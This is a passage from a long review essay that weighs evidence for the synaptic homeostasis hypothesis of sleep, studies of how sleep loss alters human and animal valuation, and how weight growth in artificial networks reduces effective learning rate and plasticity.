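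Frank's most practical objection is that waking also warms the brain and raises stress hormones. In rodent cortex, the rate of spontaneous synaptic currents rises almost ninefold for every 10°C of warming, and stress hormones can increase the number of AMPA receptors at synapses. Keeping a rodent awake raises both temperature and stress hormones, so comparing sleeping animals with sleep-deprived ones controls for the body clock but not for these effects. Timing is also a problem, because slow waves decline early in the rest phase, but most studies measured synapses after 6 to 12 hours of sleep. In the visual cortex of rats, electrical responses grew two to three hours after the rest phase began, when the hypothesis predicts they should shrink.

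Tononi and Cirelli (2012) reply in *Time to Be SHY?* that their hypothesis, SHY, is about what sleep is for, and that Frank mistook it for a hypothesis about how sleep works. Fruit flies don't have slow waves like those of mammals, but their synapses could still need weakening, and a different mechanism could do it. Tononi and Cirelli accept that SHY is wrong if synapses show no net strengthening in waking and no net weakening in sleep. Frank was unconvinced and answered in *Why I Am Not SHY* (2013).

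The distinction between function and mechanism reasonably answers the complaint about vagueness, but it doesn't address temperature or stress. Later experiments have helped answer some of the objections. Frank argued that the low level of Homer1a in the sleeping cortex should strengthen synapses. Diering and colleagues confirmed that the forebrain as a whole contained less Homer1a during sleep, but found much more of it at the synapses, where it removes receptors. Their results also provide support from an independent group.

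### How researchers keep animals awake

Researchers have used new objects, running wheels, air puffs, fresh cages and shaking to keep rodents awake. Puentes-Mestril and Aton (2017), in *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep*, warn that many experiments gave waking animals stimulation that the sleeping animals never received. The synapses may have grown because of the novelty rather than because the animals were awake. De Vivo and colleagues' naturally waking group doesn't remove this doubt, because those mice also had new objects and a running wheel.

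This objection is less damaging to the hypothesis than it may appear, because Tononi and Cirelli attribute synaptic growth to learning and so would expect more of it in an animal with more to learn. The objection does mean, however, that hours awake are a poor measure of how much synapses should have grown.

A larger problem is that sleep loss sometimes has the opposite effect. Puentes-Mestril and Aton list a study by Havekes and colleagues in which five hours without sleep reduced the density of spines in part of the mouse hippocampus by about 20%. In another experiment on their list, mice that stayed awake for about seven hours after learning a motor task formed about half as many new spines as mice that slept. Bellesi and de Vivo report in *Synapse ultrastructure across sleep and wake* that sleep deprivation lowered spine density in the hippocampus of 3-month-old rats but not of 22-month-old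 ones. Puentes-Mestril and Aton conclude that sleep can strengthen or weaken synapses, depending on what the animal experienced beforehand and which circuits that experience changed.

### Young rats whose synapses stayed the same

*Stability of neocortical synapses across sleep and wake states* (Cary and Turrigiano, 2021) reports the most careful negative result. The study was designed to compare natural sleep and waking at the same time of day with as little disturbance as possible. A program monitored brain waves, muscle activity and video from rats 25 to 31 days old, and classified their state with 93% accuracy. When a rat had spent more than 65% of four hours asleep, or more than 65% awake, the researchers immediately prepared slices of its brain. Adding a few toys was enough to extend waking in the daytime. A third group had been awake during the night.

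In the slices, the tiny currents produced when a synapse spontaneously releases transmitter did not differ in size between the groups in either the visual or the prefrontal cortex. The researchers then used light to activate the pathway from the thalamus to the visual cortex in freely moving rats. The response stayed the same even across long periods of sleep or waking.

If the hypothesis is right, the rats' age is a better explanation for this result than too little sleep. The sleeping group slept for an average of only 69% of the four hours, but the mice in Diering and colleagues' sleep phase slept for about the same share of a four-hour period, and their receptors did decline. The rats were at an age when the visual cortex is unusually changeable, and Cary and Turrigiano leave open whether the result applies to adults. Still, de Vivo and colleagues found smaller synapses after sleep in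 mice that were also about a month old. The two experiments examined different species and brain regions, and the contact area measured in the mice may change without an equal change in the current measured in the rats.

The young rats' slow waves still grew during waking and shrank during sleep, much as they do in adults. Slow waves can therefore change without a detectable change in synaptic strength, which weakens the case for using them to measure it. The sleep comment's author expected regions such as the prefrontal cortex to go out of balance first, but several hours of waking had no measurable effect there in these rats. Earlier recordings from the frontal cortex of young rats and mice had shown stronger synapses after four hours of sleep deprivation, but Puentes-Mestril and Aton note that the measurements varied widely and the change in current size was minimal.

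### When sleep would strengthen synapses

A Hebbian rule alone doesn't predict that sleep weakens synapses, because it strengthens synapses between neurons that fire together, and neurons in non-REM sleep fire in synchronized bursts. Kinoshita, Yamada and colleagues (2025) explored this with computer simulations in *A unified framework to model synaptic dynamics during the sleep–wake cycle*. They connected ten neurons to one other neuron and gave them firing patterns modelled on recordings of sleep or waking, with the same average rate in both. They then applied four learning rules, each with 1,000 different settings.

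Under the Hebbian rule, and under a version that depends on the exact timing of each signal, synapses were stronger in the sleep-like state than in the waking one. Sleep weakened synapses only when the researchers reversed the rules, so that neurons firing together weakened their connection. The results held in larger networks and in a more realistic model in which the synapses affected the firing.

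The average firing rate can reverse this result. The replies to reviewers of the preprint *Boundary conditions for synaptic homeodynamics during the sleep-wake cycle* predict that, under ordinary Hebbian rules, regions that fire more during waking than sleep will follow Tononi and Cirelli's pattern, while regions whose firing stays the same or falls during waking should do the opposite. This prediction could help explain why experiments on different regions disagree, but no experiment has confirmed it yet.

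The simulations also show that Tononi and Cirelli need to assume that the learning rule changes during sleep. They propose that low levels of noradrenaline, serotonin and other chemicals cause this change, so that activity which would strengthen a synapse in waking can at most protect it from weakening in sleep. If they are wrong, synchronized firing during sleep could add to the day's growth. Frank is sceptical because noradrenaline can promote either strengthening or weakening, depending on the region and the receptor, and the neurons that release it become more active during the first two hours of sleep after learning.

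### Downscaling is selective

Where researchers do find downscaling, it is not uniform. De Vivo and colleagues could not fit their data by shrinking every synapse by the same percentage. In their best-fitting model, about 80% of synapses shrank in proportion to their size, and the largest 20% were mostly spared. Synapses containing endosomes, small compartments that recycle receptors and membrane, were 21–25% smaller after sleep than after waking. Those without endosomes were only about 3% smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

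Diering and colleagues seem to contradict this, because the spines with the most GluA1 during waking lost the most during sleep. Regression to the mean may explain part of the disagreement. Diering and colleagues sorted spines by their waking level, then measured them again. A spine that was high partly by chance would tend to be lower the second time, even if sleep had no special effect on strong synapses. De Vivo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different animals, but they couldn't follow individual synapses from waking into sleep.

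Miyamoto, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *Net decrease in spine-surface GluA1-containing AMPA receptors after post-learning sleep*, tracked hundreds of individual spines in the motor cortex of adult mice that were learning a motor task. GluA1 declined overall during sleep, both before and after learning. The spines that had gained the most from learning kept a relative advantage, and the changes in single spines during sleep correlated with how well the mice performed afterwards.

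Selective downscaling changes the proportions between weights, unlike Alexander's example of dividing weights of 90, 50 and 30 by 100. Suppose sleep spares the strongest synapse and takes 20% off the others, leaving weights of 90, 40 and 24. If the weights were 90, 40 and 24 in the morning, sleep has restored the original balance. If they were 72, 40 and 24, waking had enlarged all three by 25% and sleep has left the strongest too large. Sleep could therefore correct or cause what is called direction drift in artificial agents. De Vivo and colleagues say they don't know how the changes are divided between waking and sleep, so their data can't distinguish these cases.

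Downscaling may also differ between brain regions, and comparing them can help show whether growth affects evaluation more than other functions. Liu, Niethard and colleagues (2024), in *Slow-wave sleep drives sleep-dependent renormalization of synaptic AMPA receptor levels*, extended the measurements to the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, body temperature and sleep. They compared 16 rats after a six-hour period in the day with 16 after a similar period at night. Synaptic GluA1 in the day group was 57.5% of the night group's level in the hypothalamus and 63.1% in the cortex, and the two regions did not differ significantly. The hypothalamus helps determine what an animal wants at a given moment, though it is not a critic. Its synapses showed no sign of growing disproportionately.

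The brainstem provides an exception to the general weakening of synapses during sleep. *Wake-active brainstem GABA neurons signal sleep pressure by upregulating AMPA receptors* (2026) describes a group of neurons in mice that help bring on recovery sleep after sleep loss. Their activity during recovery sleep was associated with higher levels of GluA1-containing receptors and other synaptic proteins. Neurons that promote sleep may need stronger synapses while those in the cortex are weakening.

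### Non-REM sleep does most of the weakening

According to the sleep comment, REM sleep scales down connections. Two experiments from 2024 tested this by removing only REM sleep. Liu and colleagues kept one group of eight rats awake for six hours, let another sleep undisturbed, and gently woke a third whenever REM sleep began. The third group had less than 1% of the normal amount of REM sleep but about as much deep non-REM sleep as the undisturbed rats.

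Total sleep deprivation raised synaptic GluA1 by about 37% in the cortex and 43% in the hypothalamus compared with undisturbed sleep. Losing only REM sleep made no difference in either region. *Effects of non-rapid eye movement sleep on the cortical synaptic expression* (Squarcio, Tononi and Cirelli, 2024) reported the same result in the cortex of adult mice after five hours. It also reported that five hours of recovery sleep after deprivation brought GluA1 back down.

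These experiments partly answer Frank's concern about stress. Although the researchers repeatedly disturbed the REM-deprived rats, these rats' receptor levels matched those of rats that slept undisturbed. However, keeping a rat awake continuously probably takes more handling and warms its brain more than depriving it only of REM sleep.

Results from longer REM deprivation don't support the comment's version either. If synapses weakened mainly during REM sleep, several days without it should leave them with more of the proteins that support strong connections. *Effects of citicoline administration on synaptic proteins* reports that 96 hours of REM deprivation lowered one such protein, PSD-95, in the hippocampus of rats and had no effect on it in the cortex.

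REM sleep may still help weaken synapses. Liu and colleagues cite other research that links this weakening to theta waves, which are typical of REM sleep. In their exploratory analysis of ten rats, those with more theta activity in REM sleep had less GluA1 in the hypothalamus. They found no relationship between GluA1 and the size of the slow waves, which is hard to reconcile with Tononi and Cirelli's feedback loop. Non-REM sleep seems necessary for most of the decline, but something other than the slow waves may cause it.

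The sleep comment's author could correct the account by moving the pruning to non-REM sleep and keeping the rest. But abnormal REM sleep would then be weak evidence about whether a person's synapses had failed to scale down.

### Waking growth has limits

Synapses seem to stop growing at some point even if an animal stays awake. Vyazovskiy and colleagues found that electrical stimulation easily strengthened synapses in the rat cortex after sleep, but not after a period awake. Tononi and Cirelli take this to mean that several hours awake bring cortical synapses close to their maximum strength. Kinoshita and colleagues' simulations also limit growth by giving every synapse a minimum and a maximum weight.

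Other processes also start to oppose the growth before sleep begins. When Diering and colleagues kept mice awake for four hours into their normal sleep phase, Homer1a still moved into the synapses, and AMPA receptor levels were the same as in sleeping mice. Liu and colleagues and Squarcio and colleagues instead found higher levels after sleep deprivation, and nobody has fully explained the difference. Diering and colleagues suggest that rising adenosine turns on downscaling in an animal that stays awake too long. Puentes-Mestril and Aton describe similar limits on signalling. During enforced waking, glutamate around neurons in the rat cortex rose for between half an hour and two hours and then fell, while the release of GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter, increased steadily.

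Frank adds that neurons in laboratory preparations can rescale their synapses within an hour without sleep. Those experiments examined strengthening after a loss of activity, so they don't prove that weakening is equally fast, but they make it less likely that a brain depends on sleep alone to keep synaptic strength in range. A sleep-deprived brain still has a limit on synaptic strength and several other active corrective processes, so it is a poor model of an artificial network whose weights can grow without limit.

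## Does lost sleep change how people and animals value things?

Losing a night's sleep can change what people and animals choose, and it can bring on mania or briefly lift depression. If overgrown synapses caused these changes, they would be the closest natural example of weight growth altering an agent's values, but the evidence for that cause is thin. Several experiments found noisier choices or poorer learning rather than new preferences. The mood changes in sleep-deprived mice depend on dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps the brain pursue rewards and learn from them.

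### Gains and losses after a night awake

In *Sleep deprivation elevates expectation of gains and attenuates response to losses*, Venkatraman and colleagues (2007) scanned the brains of 26 young adults as they gambled after 24 hours awake. Riskier choices produced more activity than usual in the right nucleus accumbens, which becomes active when people expect a reward. Losses produced less activity than usual in the insula and the orbitofrontal cortex. In a second experiment, 13 people only watched a computer's decisions, and the insula still responded less to losses.

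*Sleep Deprivation Biases the Neural Mechanisms Underlying Economic Preferences* (Venkatraman and colleagues, 2011) then found that a night awake changed the choices themselves, moving volunteers from guarding against losses towards seeking larger gains. The size of each person's shift correlated with a rise in activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area that tracks how much people value an option, and with a fall in activity in the anterior insula. Duke Chronicle's *Sleep deprivation leads to risky decisions, study finds* (2011) reports that there were 29 volunteers and quotes Venkatraman as saying that a sleep-deprived person "doesn't care as much about the losses".

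This looks like direction drift. Suppose someone must choose between a coin toss that wins $10 or loses $8 and one that wins $6 or loses $4. Both are worth $1 on average. Someone who minds losing a dollar more than they enjoy winning one will take the second toss, while someone who minds the loss less than they enjoy the win will take the first. If both feelings weakened by the same proportion, the person's choice would not change.

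Tired people could show a similar shift in preferences if they stopped reading the losses carefully, but the shift did not correlate with how much each person's alertness fell. In Scientific American's *Short on sleep, the brain optimistically favors long odds*, Venkatraman concluded that stimulants might restore alertness without correcting the bias. The lack of correlation is weak evidence for this, because with 29 people a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link.

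*Sleep Deprivation Alters Valuation Signals in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (Libedinsky, Smith and colleagues, 2011) measured how much money volunteers would give up to briefly see an attractive face. After a night without sleep, value signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex changed in proportion to how much each person's preferences changed, and independently of attention. Since money and faces changed in value relative to each other, this also looks like direction drift. Libedinsky and colleagues take the result as evidence that people construct preferences from their current state. On that view, sleep loss, like hunger, changes what a person wants without damaging the brain's ability to judge.

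### Weaker signals and noisier choices

Other experiments found that sleep loss weakens responses to both good and bad outcomes. Neuroscience News' *Sleep Loss Impairs Decision-Making* describes the largest of these scanning experiments, in which Zhuo Fang and colleagues tested 56 adults during a five-day laboratory stay. Participants played a version of the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which each pump of a virtual balloon raises the possible winnings and the risk of losing them. After a night awake, they took the same risks as when rested, but losses produced less activity in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, and wins produced less in the putamen.

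This would be scale drift if values shrank evenly, but that can't be established from the scans because the responses to wins and losses weakened in different regions. The response to losses also weakened in Venkatraman's scans, but the results for gains differed, so a dulled response to bad outcomes is the more dependable finding.

Menz and colleagues (2012) also found weaker value signals and noisier choices after sleep loss. *The impact of sleep loss on decision making* (2025), a review that reanalyses published data, reports lower sensitivity to value and more decision noise. These two effects are hard to separate because, under the softmax rule, weaker value signals change choices in the same way as following the signals less closely. If a rested person picks the better of two options 73% of the time, that falls to 62% whether the signals halve in size (scale drift) or choices follow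 them half as closely (noise). Brain scans can help by measuring the value signal separately, but a participant whose attention lapses will also show a weaker signal.

Geysen, Brands and colleagues (2026), in *Human risk taking and metabolic state*, tested 40 men after normal sleep and after a night awake. In each session, the men chose 48 times between a certain €20 and a chance of winning more, up to €80. The median share of risky choices was 38% after sleep and 44% after the night awake. This difference is in the predicted direction, but the data were about twice as likely if sleep loss had no effect as if it had one. Sleep loss also did not detectably change the brain's value signals. Geysen and colleagues describe noisier choices after sleep loss as the only credible effect, though its 95% interval reaches zero.

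These results don't fit well with the idea that synaptic growth simply enlarges values. If it did, differences between options should grow and choices should become more consistent, but the experiments that found any change of this kind found the opposite. Tononi and Cirelli's hypothesis might explain this. They argue that overly strong synapses make neurons respond to too many different inputs, which could blur the signals for different options and make choices noisier. A person could then make more mistakes without wanting anything different.

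### Changed preferences or poor learning?

Most studies find more risk-taking after sleep loss, according to *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback*, but most also use tasks that tell participants the result of each choice. Rested people may learn from their losses and become cautious, while sleep-deprived people learn less and keep gambling. The two groups would then choose differently even if they disliked losses equally.

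The paper notes that a night awake did not affect risk-seeking in tasks without feedback. In its own experiment, two nights of short sleep did not change the tendency to gamble, the distortion of probabilities, or the effect of describing the same choice as a gain or a loss. *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* likewise found that sleep-deprived people used a different strategy to choose but disliked uncertainty and losses as much as before.

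Lost sleep seems to make feedback less effective. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours and tested them on a dice-gambling game. The students made riskier choices, and the effects of sleep loss often appeared after 15 or 20 hours. They also made poorer use of bad results, though they used good results as well as before.

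Learning of this kind could itself change what a person values. Suppose someone keeps a running estimate V of a gamble and updates it after each result r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The gamble wins 1 or loses 1 with equal chance, so its true value is 0. With the same learning rate α for wins and losses, the estimate V averages 0. If α is 0.1 after a win but only 0.05 after a loss, V settles around 0.33, and the gamble looks better than a certain payment of 0.2. The preference has reversed without any overall growth in synaptic strength. This reversal could persist after a good night's sleep, until new results corrected the estimate.

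Twelve hours of sleep deprivation did not clearly change rats' preference between a safe lever and a risky one when they had already learned the odds (p = 0.21). In this pilot experiment, from *Risk-Based Decision Making*, the safe lever always gave one reward and the risky lever gave four or none.

Sex differences may explain some of the disagreement. *Framing effect* mentions a study in which sleep loss made people take fewer risks, which later work confirmed only for women. Geysen et al. and Xu et al. tested only men.

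### A week of short nights

Repeated short nights may affect risk-taking in a way that one sleepless night does not. Medical Xpress' *Insufficient sleep may lead to increased risk-taking behavior* (2017) describes how Angelina Maric and colleagues compared people's financial risk-taking after regular sleep, after one night awake and after seven nights of restricted sleep. Only the seven short nights increased risk-seeking, and participants didn't notice the change. The increase was related to weaker slow waves in one part of the brain during the preceding sleep. University of Zurich's *Lack of sleep increases risk seeking* identifies that part as the right prefrontal cortex and quotes Christian Baumann, one of the researchers, who attributes the behaviour partly to the region's failure to recover.

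The Zurich experiment is the human result that best fits the sleep comment, because the change built up over days, involved the prefrontal cortex, and affected judgement in a way that participants couldn't detect. It connects poor local sleep with risk-taking but doesn't show what happened to the synapses. Under Tononi and Cirelli's hypothesis, weak slow waves could mean either that sleep failed to scale the synapses down or that the synapses were not very strong to begin with, since strong synapses are supposed to produce large waves. And in Cary and Turrigiano's young rats, slow waves changed without any detectable change in synaptic strength.

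### Food, effort and drugs

Sleep loss affects some preferences more than others, as direction drift would. Libedinsky, Massar and colleagues (2013), in *Sleep Deprivation Effects on Monetary Rewards*, ran three experiments with 77 adults in total. Sleep-deprived participants were less willing to work for money but no less willing to wait for it. The review *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* lists another experiment, in which a sleepless night did not affect how 29 people adjusted their waiting times. However, effort may really be harder for an exhausted person, so avoiding it could be a sound judgement about the body's changed state.

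Sleep loss also makes people value food more. In *Sleep deprivation selectively upregulates an amygdala–hypothalamic circuit involved in food reward*, 32 healthy men bid for snacks and trinkets after a normal night and after a night awake. They offered more for the snacks only when sleep-deprived, although they reported similar hunger both times. Value signals for food also increased in the hypothalamus, where Liu and colleagues had found higher levels of synaptic AMPA receptors in sleep-deprived rats. The two findings may be related, but sleep deprivation also raised the men's levels of one form of ghrelin, an appetite hormone, which could have affected how much they wanted food.

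In *Nucleus accumbens dynamics in food reward seeking and regulation by sleep*, Almeida Rojo, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained mice to press a lever for sugar pellets, then kept them awake for four hours. The mice pressed more often, but activity fell in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. In another test, the lever delivered nothing for half an hour, then worked normally for the next half-hour. In rested mice, the accumbens responded very little until the pellets returned. After sleep loss, its response differed much less between the two periods. The mice wanted sugar more, but this part of the brain had become worse at registering whether sugar was available.

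Experiments on the connections into the accumbens are also evidence against overgrowth. University of Pittsburgh's *Dissecting the Neural Circuity Underlying Sleep-Mediated Regulation of Reward* reports that sleep loss weakened transmission from part of the amygdala to the accumbens. The researchers suggest that this increases the drive to approach sugar without making the sugar more rewarding. Sleep loss also weakens the connection from the medial prefrontal cortex to the accumbens, and strengthening that connection with light returned sleep-deprived mice's sugar-seeking to normal.

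In *Chemogenetic inhibition of the medial prefrontal cortex* (2016), McEown, Takata and colleagues deprived mice mainly of REM sleep for 25 to 48 hours. The mice ate larger amounts of highly palatable food, and silencing the medial prefrontal cortex reversed the increase in sugar consumption. Liu and colleagues and Squarcio and colleagues found that losing only REM sleep did not raise synaptic AMPA receptor levels in the cortex. The latter experiments lasted only five or six hours, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that appetite can change without the synaptic growth that the hypothesis requires.

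Sleep loss can also strengthen a preference while an animal is learning it. Bjorness and Greene (2020), in *Sleep Deprivation Enhances Cocaine Conditioned Place Preference*, gave mice cocaine in a particular place and later tested how strongly they preferred that place. Keeping the mice awake just before the training sessions strengthened the preference at doses of 3 and 8 milligrams per kilogram, but not at 15. A drug that blocks one of the receptors for orexin, a chemical that promotes wakefulness, reduced the effect. The chemicals that kept the mice awake may therefore have strengthened the preference they learned.

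### Mania and the relief of depression

Sleep deprivation can trigger a manic episode in people with bipolar disorder, as The Scientist's *All-nighters Sometimes Combat Depression* notes. It can also briefly relieve depression, an effect Scott Alexander set out to explain. If overgrown synapses cause both effects, keeping an animal awake should enlarge synapses in circuits that affect mood, and removing the growth should reverse the mood change.

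Mingzheng Wu and colleagues came close to running this test in mice in *Dopamine pathways mediating affective state transitions after sleep loss* (2023). They built an automatic system that kept mice awake for 12 hours with little stress. The mice became more active, aggressive and sexually driven. Sleep loss also reversed learned helplessness, a model of depression in which an animal that has experienced unavoidable shocks stops trying to escape even when it can.

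Dopamine release rose in three of the four regions that the team examined. The researchers then inhibited the dopamine neurons supplying each region separately. Lan, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Dopamine release after acute sleep deprivation*, set out the results:

| Region receiving dopamine | Dopamine release during sleep loss | Effect of inhibiting its supply |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens | Rose | Reversed the extra movement |
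| Medial prefrontal cortex | Rose | Reversed the aggression and the antidepressant effect |
| Hypothalamus | Rose | Reversed the extra sexual behaviour |
| Dorsal striatum | No change | None |

The mouse results suggest that several separate changes can happen together and look like the single upward shift in valence that Byrnes used to explain mania. In Northwestern University's *One sleepless night can rapidly reverse depression for several days* (2023), Yevgenia Kozorovitskiy, who led the research, says that dopamine neurons are "not just this monolithic population that simply predicts rewards". But hyperactive mice are only a rough model of mania, and these mice had no genetic predisposition to mood disorders.

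### New spines in the prefrontal cortex

Wu and colleagues also found synaptic growth in the medial prefrontal cortex, where neurons had more dendritic spines a day after the sleep loss. When they removed the dopamine receptor D1 from this region, sleep loss no longer made it easier for new spines to form. When they used a light-activated protein to dismantle recently active synapses a day after the sleep loss, the helplessness returned.

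This is good evidence that synaptic growth after sleep loss can maintain a change in mood. It supports Alexander's version of the hypothesis, in which depressed brains have too few synapses or weak ones, better than the sleep comment's version, in which failed pruning causes depression. Neither version includes a role for dopamine, but the growth depended on a dopamine signal and occurred in a circuit that the signal reached, so it did not simply accumulate from a day's learning.

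Lan and colleagues point out that blocking the new spines did not remove the immediate improvement, so something else must start the antidepressant effect. In mice, the effect lasted at least 72 hours, long after they could sleep again, whereas in Alexander's account a patient's depression returns with sleep. Lan and colleagues consider the mouse result consistent with a clinical study of bipolar disorder, but that study combined sleep deprivation with other treatment, so it doesn't show how long the effect of a sleepless night alone lasts.

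Another mouse study, *The mPFC molecular clock mediates the effects of sleep deprivation*, complicates the idea that growth brings relief. In stressed mice, a depression-like state disturbed the daily rhythms of synaptic AMPA receptors in the medial prefrontal cortex and of Homer1a, the protein that Diering and colleagues linked to receptor removal. In mice without a key clock gene in this region's excitatory neurons, sleep loss no longer changed Homer1a or behaviour. A drug that acts on the clock also suppressed sleep loss's antidepressant effect. A night awake may therefore help partly by resetting a daily rhythm or by starting to weaken synapses.

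The changes in spines also differ between neighbouring brain regions. In *Regulation of dendritic spines in the amygdala following sleep deprivation*, sleep-deprived mice had fewer spines than controls in the basolateral amygdala but more in the lateral and central amygdala. The amygdala helps attach emotional significance to events, so uneven changes within it could alter how an animal values one thing relative to another. However, the study had only five or six mice in each group and measured spines, not preferences.

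### Dopamine receptors and a tired prefrontal cortex

Dopamine could also alter people's choices without changing the size of synapses. *Reduced sleep duration mediates decreases in striatal D2/D3 receptor availability* (Wiers, Shumay et al., 2016) cites studies in which healthy volunteers had fewer available D2 and D3 dopamine receptors in the striatum after sleep deprivation. The striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, helps select actions. *Neurophysiological Effects of Sleep Deprivation in Healthy Adults, a Pilot Study* suggests that a reduced response from D2 receptors may be the brain's reaction to an initial rise in dopamine. That study was small and tested everyone in the same order, and the paper calls for replication.

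The same receptors also affect attention. In *Association between striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptors and brain activation during visual attention*, Tomasi, Wang and Volkow (2016) scanned 14 men when rested and when sleep-deprived. Men with more of these receptors in the striatum had more activity in the thalamus during a visual attention task. A change in dopamine signalling could therefore make people value rewards differently, notice them less reliably, or both, which makes it harder to separate changed values from inattention.

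*The Mind After Midnight* reports that the slow brain activity that builds up with lost sleep is greatest over the prefrontal cortex, which helps people assess risk and restrain impulses. Prefrontal fatigue could therefore impair judgement before it impairs sight or movement, as the sleep comment predicted, even if synaptic scaling is working normally. A tired person might value a risky option the same as when rested but be worse at resisting it.

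No known human study has measured both synaptic strength and valuation in the same people after sleep loss. The nearest equivalent in animals is Wu and colleagues' experiment, which dismantled synapses and observed a change in behaviour. But it tested learned helplessness, which measures whether a mouse will try to escape rather than how it values different outcomes. A direct test of the hypothesis would offer each animal a choice between outcomes, such as a safe reward and a larger risky one, and measure its synapses before and after recovery sleep.

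### What recovery sleep reverses

Recovery sleep appears to reverse some of these changes, but few experiments followed them closely. Wu and colleagues' mice lost their hyperactivity, aggression and heightened sex drive within 24 to 48 hours, though Lan and colleagues say that sleep's role in this still needs confirmation. *Sleep deprivation causes memory deficits by negatively impacting neuronal connectivity* (Havekes and colleagues) found that sleep restored the dendritic spines that mice had lost in the hippocampus after five hours awake. That loss is disputed, because *Five Hours Total Sleep Deprivation Does Not Affect CA1 Dendritic Length* (Brodin, Gabulya and colleagues, 2022) found no change in the same area after the same time awake.

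The evidence about human preferences is weaker. Geysen and colleagues tested each man in two sessions a week apart, with half starting rested and half starting sleep-deprived. This design compares the two states but can't show when a preference returns to normal after sleep. That would require testing the same people before sleep loss, immediately after it and again after each recovery night. The later tests should also separate the effect of tiredness on choices from the effect of what people learned while tired, because sleep may restore alertness without correcting a bad estimate learned in that state.

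## Why do the weights of artificial networks grow, and how does growth affect learning?

Cortical synapses seem to approach a maximum strength after several hours awake, but the weights of an artificial network have no such limit, and ordinary training tends to enlarge them. In a network with normalization layers, larger weights make each update change the network's behaviour less, until it hardly changes at all, so an agent keeps old value judgements after they have become wrong. Without normalization layers, larger weights make each update change behaviour more, and the agent's judgements become unstable.

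### Steps at right angles

Because a normalization layer divides out the overall size of the weights before it, moving those weights directly outward or inward leaves the error unchanged. The gradient therefore has no component in that direction. It lies at right angles to the list of weights:

w · g = 0

Plain gradient descent moves the weights by ηg at each update, so Pythagoras' theorem gives their new size:

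new norm² = old norm² + (step length)²

If a network's weights are 3 and 4, a step of length 1 at right angles to them changes them to 2.2 and 4.6, and the squared norm rises from 25 to 26. Starting from the same weights, a step in the opposite direction gives 3.8 and 3.4, and the squared norm also rises to 26. Later steps can't undo the growth, because each new gradient is at right angles to the current weights.

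If every step has length s, the norm after t steps is √(n₀² + ts²), where n₀ is the starting norm. With steps of 0.1, a norm of 10 reaches 30 after 80,000 updates. Under the right-angle rule, the norm eventually grows with the square root of the number of steps, although Lyle and colleagues describe the growth in an appendix as proportional to the number of steps. An optimizer is the procedure that turns gradients into updates. The rule is only approximate for Adam, the most widely used optimizer, because Adam scales the step for each weight separately. Many developers also use weight decay, which counters the growth by shrinking every weight slightly at each update.

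Weights usually grow in networks without normalization too, for other reasons. A classifier can often lower its error just by enlarging its weights, since this makes its correct predictions more confident. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) describes a different cause of weight growth in critics. As an agent improves, its critic has to predict larger future rewards. Networks tend to fit large targets by enlarging their weights, even when adjusting a bias would be enough. While the predictions lag behind the targets, the squared errors also produce large gradients, which enlarge the weights further.

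This is a reason to expect more growth in a critic than in the rest of an agent, as the hypothesis requires. The pressure comes from the size of the numbers a critic must predict, whereas the sleep comment's reason is how fast the critic changes. A designer could remove much of this pressure by rescaling the rewards.

### The effective learning rate

Large weights are harder to turn. A sideways step of 0.1 turns a list of weights with a norm of 10 by about 0.57 degrees, but turns one with a norm of 30 by only 0.19 degrees. In a normalized network the direction of the weights determines the output, so the same step now achieves a third as much. For updates of fixed length, the effective learning rate is

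η / norm

Adam comes close to this case because it largely divides out the size of the gradient. In plain gradient descent the norm counts twice, because larger weights also shrink the gradient. The effective learning rate is then

η / norm²

When the weight norm rises from 10 to 30, the effective learning rate falls to a third if updates have a fixed length. With plain gradient descent, it falls to a ninth, from η/100 to η/900.

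Over many updates, the rate of learning falls as 1/√t in both cases. With fixed-length steps, the rate is inversely proportional to the norm, which eventually grows as √t. With plain gradient descent, the shrinking gradient slows the norm's growth to about the fourth root of t, but the rate is inversely proportional to the square of the norm. (This assumes that the gradient would stay the same size if the norm did.) An agent that has made a hundred times as many updates would therefore learn at about a tenth of the rate with the same settings.

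Twan van Laarhoven described this side effect of normalization in 2017, and Lyle and colleagues developed the current account of it in continually learning agents. In one experiment, they trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. They let the first network's weights grow freely. In the second, they restored the weights to their original norm after every update and adjusted each layer's learning rate to match the first network's effective rate. The two networks then learned identically, as the algebra requires, so growth in the weights before a normalization layer affects learning only by changing its speed. Even a single learning-rate adjustment for the whole network almost closed the gap between the two.

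### The random-label experiment

Lyle and colleagues then tested what happens when a network has to keep learning. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. Then they replaced the labels with new random ones and continued training, and repeated this 500 times.

The weights grew in both versions of the network, and both did worse on later sets of labels. Without normalization, the output became more and more sensitive to small changes in the weights, until training was unstable. With normalization, this sensitivity fell sharply, and the network nearly stopped learning.

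In a third version, the researchers shrank the normalized network's weights back to their original norm after each set of labels. This changed only the size of the weights, leaving the network's output and the direction of each layer's weights the same. The network kept learning as well as one with fresh random weights, even after hundreds of relabelings, which is strong evidence that growth caused the failure in the normalized network. The unnormalized network doesn't allow such a clean test, because shrinking its weights would also change its output.

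Random labels are a harsh test because the labels change abruptly and nothing the network memorizes for one set helps with the next. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when the environment changes gradually. Cursor's coding agent may be closer to the gradual case, since its users probably want much the same things from one five-hour cycle to the next.

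### When slower learning helps

The drop in effective learning rate that comes with weight growth isn't always harmful, even to an agent's values. Rainbow is an agent that learns Atari games by estimating the value of each action, meaning how much reward it will lead to. When Lyle and colleagues kept Rainbow's effective learning rate constant by holding its weight norm fixed, it played many games worse than when its weights could grow, and in some it made no progress.

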